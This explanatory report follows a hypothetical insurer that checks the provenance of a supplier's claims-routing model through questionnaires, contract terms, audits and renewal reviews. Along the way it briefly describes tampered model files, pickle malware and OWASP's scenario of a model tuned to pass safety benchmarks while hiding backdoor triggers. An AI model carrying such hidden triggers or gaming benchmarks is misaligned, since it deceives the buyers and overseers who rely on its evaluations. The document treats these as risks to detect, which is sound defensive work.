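A company that buys a model from Larkfield usually receives only the evidence it asks for. It tends to send a questionnaire before the purchase, then write promises into the contract, then request audit reports until renewal. Standard questionnaires now cover models, but most of the questions are about whether the supplier has a process, and a supplier can answer yes without looking at any files. Audit certificates have a similar limit. LiteLLM's website was advertising two of them when attackers published malware under its name in the spring.

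### The questionnaire

Suppose the insurer's purchasing team sends Larkfield a questionnaire about ClaimSorter 3.2 in September 2026, two months before Tarn Labs announces its break-in. The team probably didn't write the questionnaire itself. Shared Assessments, a membership organisation for people who manage supplier risk, publishes the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire, or SIG. According to Shared Assessments' *Coming Soon* (2025), thousands of organisations use it. The 2026 edition added references to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, and covers data collection, training, deployment and monitoring.

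Mitratech's *SIG 2026* notes that this edition of the questionnaire added no new risk domain. Some of the new questions require suppliers to show they know their own critical dependencies, which for Larkfield would mean Tarn Labs. Mitratech, which sells software with the questionnaire built in, also tells buyers that checking suppliers' AI is now "mandatory", but it cites no law that makes it so for buyers in general.

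The AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that writes security checklists, is more detailed. It has 247 controls in 18 domains and a matching questionnaire of 320 questions (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). Only 13 of the controls are in the model security domain. Much of the rest is ordinary cloud security, which seems a sensible balance because most of the documented harm has come from stolen passwords and common malware.

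The controls on tampering are fairly specific. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells a supplier to do the following:

- scan model files at each step of the service's life and at every handover
- compare the hashes of saved models at least once a year, and after any change of hands
- sign models, and check the signature whenever a model changes hands or a program loads it from storage
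- use secure file formats "where applicable"
- keep a bill of materials for the service and review it at least once a year

Few companies could say yes to all of these. KServe, the program that Kliukovkin studied, did not verify models when it loaded them, so a company that runs models on it would have to add that check itself. The control on file formats is the weakest because it names no format, and the words "where applicable" could let a supplier keep using pickle. Its auditing notes were written for model providers but describe the duties of companies that connect models to other tools, so an auditor who followed them closely would check the wrong things.

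Some questions in commercial questionnaires are much easier to satisfy. ProcessUnity, which sells software for managing supplier risk, added an AI domain with eight controls to its questionnaire in March 2026. One item begins, "Is there a process in place to log all AI model versions". Larkfield could truthfully answer yes, but the insurer would learn nothing about where version 12 came from.

Buyers can also base their questions on security advice. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, an entry in its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, warns that published models come with "no strong provenance assurances". In one of its scenarios, an attacker fine-tunes a popular open model to do well on insurance tasks and score highly on safety benchmarks, but leaves in hidden triggers. Because a supplier can train a model to pass a published benchmark, OWASP advises buyers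 to test a model on the work they plan to give it.

### Getting past "yes"

Larkfield's sales staff will probably fill in the questionnaire first, and they want to finish it quickly. The table lists some replies they might send and the records the insurer should ask for next.

| Subject | First reply | What the insurer should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Log of model versions | "Yes" | Registry entries for claims-router 11, 12 and 13, with the hash, date and approver of each |
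| Scans at handover | "Yes, with leading tools" | One report from the day Tarn-7B arrived and one from the day ClaimSorter shipped, with settings and unreadable files |
| Hash checks | "We use SHA-256" | The hash of each base model on arrival, and the source of the value Larkfield compared it with |
| Signatures | "We sign our releases" | The identity that signs, and a note of which outside components arrived unsigned |
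| Dependencies | "We build on respected open models" | The names of Tarn Labs, the labelling contractor and the cloud provider, and what each of them could alter |
| Resistance to attack | A benchmark score | Results on claims letters, including some that a tester wrote to mislead the model |

The row on hash checks could have exposed the attack. Larkfield's records list different hashes for its March and June copies of Tarn-7B. Publishers replace files for harmless reasons, such as to correct a settings file, so a mismatch alone is not proof of tampering. But if an insurer had asked why the hashes differed, the question would have prompted an email to Tarn Labs, which might have found the intruder's file in September instead of November.

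A buyer can't question every supplier this closely. According to Mitratech, the SIG comes in three preset depths (Lite, Core and Detail) so buyers can ask more of riskier suppliers. The short version would be enough for ClaimSorter, which only chooses a department, perhaps with the two rows on hashes and dependencies added. PremiumGuide helps to price health insurance, so it warrants the long version.

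### The contract

A questionnaire answer describes how things stood on the day Larkfield wrote it. If the insurer wants the answer to stay true, or wants compensation if it proves false, the contract should repeat it as a promise.

The law firm Foley has proposed terms for manufacturers that would suit most buyers. Its *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance* opens with the example of a factory whose AI inspection tool begins to miss defects after the vendor updates the model. The cause could be ordinary drift, poisoned training data, a tampered model file, a flawed library or an outside service the vendor never mentioned. Without records of the model and its updates, the manufacturer may be unable to identify the cause and therefore to decide who should pay.

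The table shows what each of Foley's main terms, applied to ClaimSorter, would achieve in November, when Tarn Labs publishes the hash of the tampered file.

| Term | What Larkfield would promise | Effect in November |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A bill of materials covering models, datasets, libraries and outside services | The insurer can search for the hash itself |
| Notice of changes | Warning before a material change reaches live use | None for the tampering; it applies when Larkfield replaces version 3.2 |
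| Warranty | Records that are materially accurate and complete | None, because Larkfield's records were accurate |
| Notice of compromise | Prompt word of any compromised component | Larkfield has to call |
| Audit rights | Access and cooperation if inaccurate records contribute to a failure | None, for the same reason |
| Subcontractors | The same duties for Larkfield's own suppliers | Binds the labelling contractor but not Tarn Labs |
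| Evidence | Kept files, logs and version history | Investigators can test claims-router 12 |

The warranty did not protect the insurer, though a buyer might expect it to help more than any other term. Larkfield correctly recorded the hash of the file it downloaded, but the problem was in the file itself. The insurer would need a different promise, for example that Larkfield compares every outside model with a signature or hash obtained somewhere other than the download page, and tells the insurer when none exists. Larkfield could keep that promise, whereas few suppliers would sign a warranty that a model contains no backdoor, and Goldwasser and colleagues' proof suggests that none could verify that claim.

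Foley's audit right also seems too narrow. It applies only after inaccurate records have contributed to a failure, but a buyer often needs the audit to find out whether the records are accurate. The Cloud Security Alliance lists a right to audit among the basic terms of any service agreement, without that condition. EU law gives banks this right for their important services. Larkfield might reasonably ask the insurer to pay for inspections and to limit them to one a year unless there has been an incident.

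Whether Larkfield must give notice of a change depends on whether the change counts as material. Larkfield may consider a retrained model with the same accuracy a minor update, while the insurer cares that every weight has changed. The contract could avoid this dispute by requiring notice before any change to the model bundle's hash, except for urgent security fixes, which Larkfield could report afterwards.

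Larkfield can write the subcontractor duties into its agreement with the labelling contractor, but no wording can bind Tarn Labs, which has signed nothing and offers Tarn-7B without any warranty under the Apache 2.0 licence. Larkfield therefore bears the risk of a bad base model unless the contract moves that risk to the insurer, which Larkfield's lawyers will probably try to do.

Keeping the evidence is cheap by comparison. A copy of claims-router 12 is 14 gigabytes. At two cents per gigabyte a month, roughly what large cloud companies charge, Larkfield could keep it for five years for about $17. Logs take more care, since some contain personal data that Larkfield must eventually delete. Foley warns that a vendor's statements about itself may not be enough in a serious lawsuit or investigation. If Larkfield keeps the copy, an outside expert can examine it directly.

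### What the auditors look at

Most suppliers would rather send an audit report than let each customer inspect them. The most common type in the United States is SOC 2, a report by an independent accountant under rules set by the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. It covers security controls and, if the supplier chooses, controls for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. For a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses whether the controls were well designed on one date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year. The accountant might pick 25 people who left the supplier during that period and check that it closed their accounts in time.

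ISO/IEC 42001 specifically covers AI management. A certified company runs an AI management system, which KPMG (2025) describes as a structured set of policies, processes and controls for designing, developing, deploying and using AI. The certifier reads the policies, interviews staff and checks that the company follows its own rules, such as assessing each system's risks and recording where its data came from. The company may omit controls on the standard's list if it justifies doing so. Certifiers return every year for a smaller surveillance audit.

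A certificate may cover only some of a company's services. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced in November 2024 that its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covered Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. The first surveillance audit, a year later, produced no findings. Bedrock offers models from several other companies, but the certificate is evidence of how Amazon runs the service, so a customer who uses one of those models learns little from it about how the model was trained.

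Newer certificates deal with AI products more directly. AIUC-1 is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's standard for AI agents. In October 2026 the company and the AICPA announced a joint assurance certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*), which they call the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's scheme, STAR for AI, has a level 1, where the supplier publishes its answers to the 320 questions in a public registry, and a level 2, where an outside auditor checks the supplier against the matrix.

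Bregkou compared the matrix with five other documents and counted how many of its 247 controls each one covers.

| Document | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4, German criteria for AI cloud services | 210 | 34 | 3 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| AIUC-1 | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST's AI risk framework and its companion on generative AI | 18 | 119 | 110 |

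These counts come from the organisation that wrote the matrix and runs a certificate based on it, so they naturally favour its own list. Despite ISO/IEC 42001's high score, a company certified to it may never have signed a model file. Bregkou describes that standard as setting high-level objectives and the matrix as explaining how to meet them, so "fully" seems to mean that both address a subject.

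The low score for AIUC-1 is mostly deliberate, because it leaves 97 of the 104 missing controls to SOC 2 and the general security standard ISO 27001. The other seven are real gaps, including safe serialisation and a bill of materials, the two controls most directly relevant to pickle malware and to the search Larkfield had to make. Bregkou looked at the edition from the second quarter of 2026, so a buyer should check whether a later one has added them.

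### From the certificate to one file

Even an audit against the full matrix provides little evidence about claims-router 12 in particular. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines, the auditor asks for a list of every model the company developed or changed during the period, checks it against the training logs for omissions, and then chooses a sample. For each sampled model, the auditor looks for records such as threat models, scan reports and security tests.

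Sampling is a good way to test a process. Suppose Larkfield changed 60 models in the year and the auditor examines ten. If engineers skipped the scan on one model, the auditor has a one-in-six chance of picking it. If they skipped it on three, the auditor has a 43% chance of picking at least one. The insurer, which runs only one of the 60, can't tell from the report whether its model was in the sample.

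The auditor also looks for the scan report but seldom repeats the scan. Tarn-7B would probably have passed the audit, because Larkfield could produce a clean report and a correctly recorded hash for a file that an intruder had altered. A certificate is evidence that Larkfield's staff follow their stated procedures, so to learn about the file itself, the insurer has to check it or ask for a report that gives its hash.

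A certified company can also fail in the areas its certificates cover. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that LiteLLM's website described the company as certified for SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. In its own account of the attack, LiteLLM listed three things that made the damage worse: a build environment shared between jobs, long-lived publishing credentials stored in the machine's settings, and a security scanner, Trivy, that it had not pinned to a known version. All three are ordinary failures of access control and supplier management, which SOC 2 is supposed to cover. TechInformed notes that one of the standard SOC 2 criteria, CC 9.2, covers vendor management.

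The reports are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the auditors missed these weaknesses, never examined them, or finished their audits before the weaknesses arose. A separate dispute complicates the question. TechCrunch reported that Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification. An anonymous author had accused Delve of producing fake audit reports. Delve denies this and says independent licensed auditors issue all final reports. It has offered customers free repeat audits.

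LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would seek both credentials again with a different compliance firm and was looking for independent auditors. The company has since announced in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* that the SOC 2 report is ready.

### Renewal

A year after signing, the insurer must decide whether to keep ClaimSorter. Larkfield sends its latest SOC 2 report, which covers the 12 months to March 2027. The renewal is in September, so the report doesn't cover the six months before it. Suppliers often fill such a gap with a letter stating that nothing important has changed, but no auditor has tested that statement.

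Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* suggests asking whether an audit report covers the systems the buyer uses, when the testing took place and what has changed since, and who the auditor was and whether they had a conflict of interest. It adds that a buyer should be curious about a clean record across dozens or hundreds of organisations. The first question catches a common problem. A report on Larkfield's office network and customer database, for example, might leave out the service on which it trains models.

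The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) also says the buyer should check the report for gaps that matter to its own use, follow up on the serious findings, and confirm that the supplier's fixes deal with the risk to its own systems.

The insurer also has evidence independent of Larkfield, because its own servers hold every version of ClaimSorter it installed during the year. If those versions contain five different model hashes, Larkfield has changed the model four times. If the insurer has received only three notices, Larkfield has broken the notice clause, regardless of the report's findings. Comparing the hashes with the notices takes an afternoon. The best time to raise a discrepancy is at renewal, when Larkfield wants the insurer to sign again.

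### How strong the demand is

*Enterprise AI Due Diligence* summarises the best available survey of what buyers do, a September 2025 survey by Ethisphere, SpeakUp and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine of ethics and compliance teams at 136 organisations. According to that summary, only 15% had clauses on AI in their codes of conduct for suppliers, and 14% had audited at least half of their suppliers. The 15% is about 20 organisations, and its margin of error would be around six percentage points either way if the sample were random, which it may not have been.

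All three sponsors sell services to compliance departments and benefit if the results are worrying. The headline claim that 85% lack adequate safeguards should carry little weight, because that figure may simply be everyone outside the 15%, and a company can put its AI terms in contracts instead of a code of conduct. The summary gives no method for its forecast that 70% of buyers will require evidence by 2027. The results give only a rough impression that most large buyers had made little progress with AI suppliers a year ago, and that few audit any suppliers.

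Preparations for certifying AI management systems are another sign of demand. ISO (2025), the international standards body, published rules in July 2025 for the firms that audit and certify these systems. By March 2026 the British certifier BSI (2026) had accreditation from national bodies in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which suggests that it expects customers. But even a large number of certificates would be a poor measure of demand for model evidence, because each one gives little information about a model.

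Large security companies have bought several specialists. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, which tested models for weaknesses, in 2024, and Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, the company behind ModelScan, in 2025. In September 2025 Check Point announced that it was buying Lakera, and F5 announced that it was buying CalypsoAI. Both Lakera and CalypsoAI mainly filter the inputs and outputs of running models. These deals are evidence of what the acquirers expect to sell, and they suggest that much of the money is going into protecting live systems, where a buyer can see the product working, and less into checking where models come from.

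Insurers could create stronger demand, because a company that wants cover has to answer their questions. The law firm Morgan Lewis discusses the G7 list in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) and includes insurance questionnaires, contracts and purchasing rules among the ways voluntary guidance can gain practical force. It gives no example of an insurer that already asks for an AI bill of materials. AIUC's involvement in certification fits the same idea. An insurer has almost no claims history for poisoned models to base a price on, so it may use an audit instead.

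Friedman and Leiserson, who want more of this evidence, concede that market signals for AI bills of materials are still immature. Overall, demand seems real but weak, because the standard forms include the questions but it is much less clear how often buyers reject a supplier over the answers.

### Box-ticking, small suppliers and refusals

Critics say questionnaires reward suppliers who are good at filling in forms, and LiteLLM's case gives them some support. Defenders would reply that an audit lowers the risk without removing it, and that a company with no audit may be worse. "Do you have a vendor management policy?" would not have found LiteLLM's weakness, but "Do you fix the version of every tool that runs in your release process?" might have, and an engineer can answer it in a minute. A buyer with limited time would do better to send ten specific questions like this than 300 general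 ones.

Long forms are also a heavier burden on small suppliers. If Larkfield needs ten minutes for each of 320 questions, one questionnaire takes 53 hours. If 40 of its 140 customers each send a different form of that length, answering them all takes more than 2,100 hours, over a year's work for one person. A large competitor would have a department to answer the same forms.

A shared form removes most of this burden. Larkfield could publish its answers once through STAR for AI, then spend perhaps two hours on each customer's extra questions, about 130 hours in all. This works only if customers accept the shared answers, and purchasing departments like their own forms. The outside audit at level 2 is harder for a small company because much of the cost doesn't depend on how many customers the company has. The insurer could accept level 1 from Larkfield and check a few answers itself, and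 would probably learn more about ClaimSorter that way.

Volunteers who maintain open-source libraries have the best case for refusing a buyer's questionnaire, because the buyer is asking them to work for free. They have no contract with the insurer and may have written the code years ago for their own use. Larkfield chose the library and earns money from the product, so it is the one responsible. It can pin the version, check the hash, scan the package and, if it depends heavily on the project, pay someone to maintain it.

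Large model developers have the staff to answer buyers' questions but choose not to, and a mid-sized insurer can't make them give up trade secrets or change their standard terms. Foley suggests asking instead for an independent security review, disclosure in stages under stricter confidentiality, or escrow, where a neutral third party holds the records and releases them if an agreed event occurs, such as a confirmed break-in.

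These are sensible, but the developer has to agree to them too and has little reason to for one customer. Very large buyers, or many buyers using the same wording, would have a better chance. In the meantime, the insurer can ask for things that reveal no secrets, such as a fixed model version, notice before the developer retires it, and the exact scope of any certificate. If the insurer needs to check the actual model file, it will have to choose a product built on an open-weight model.
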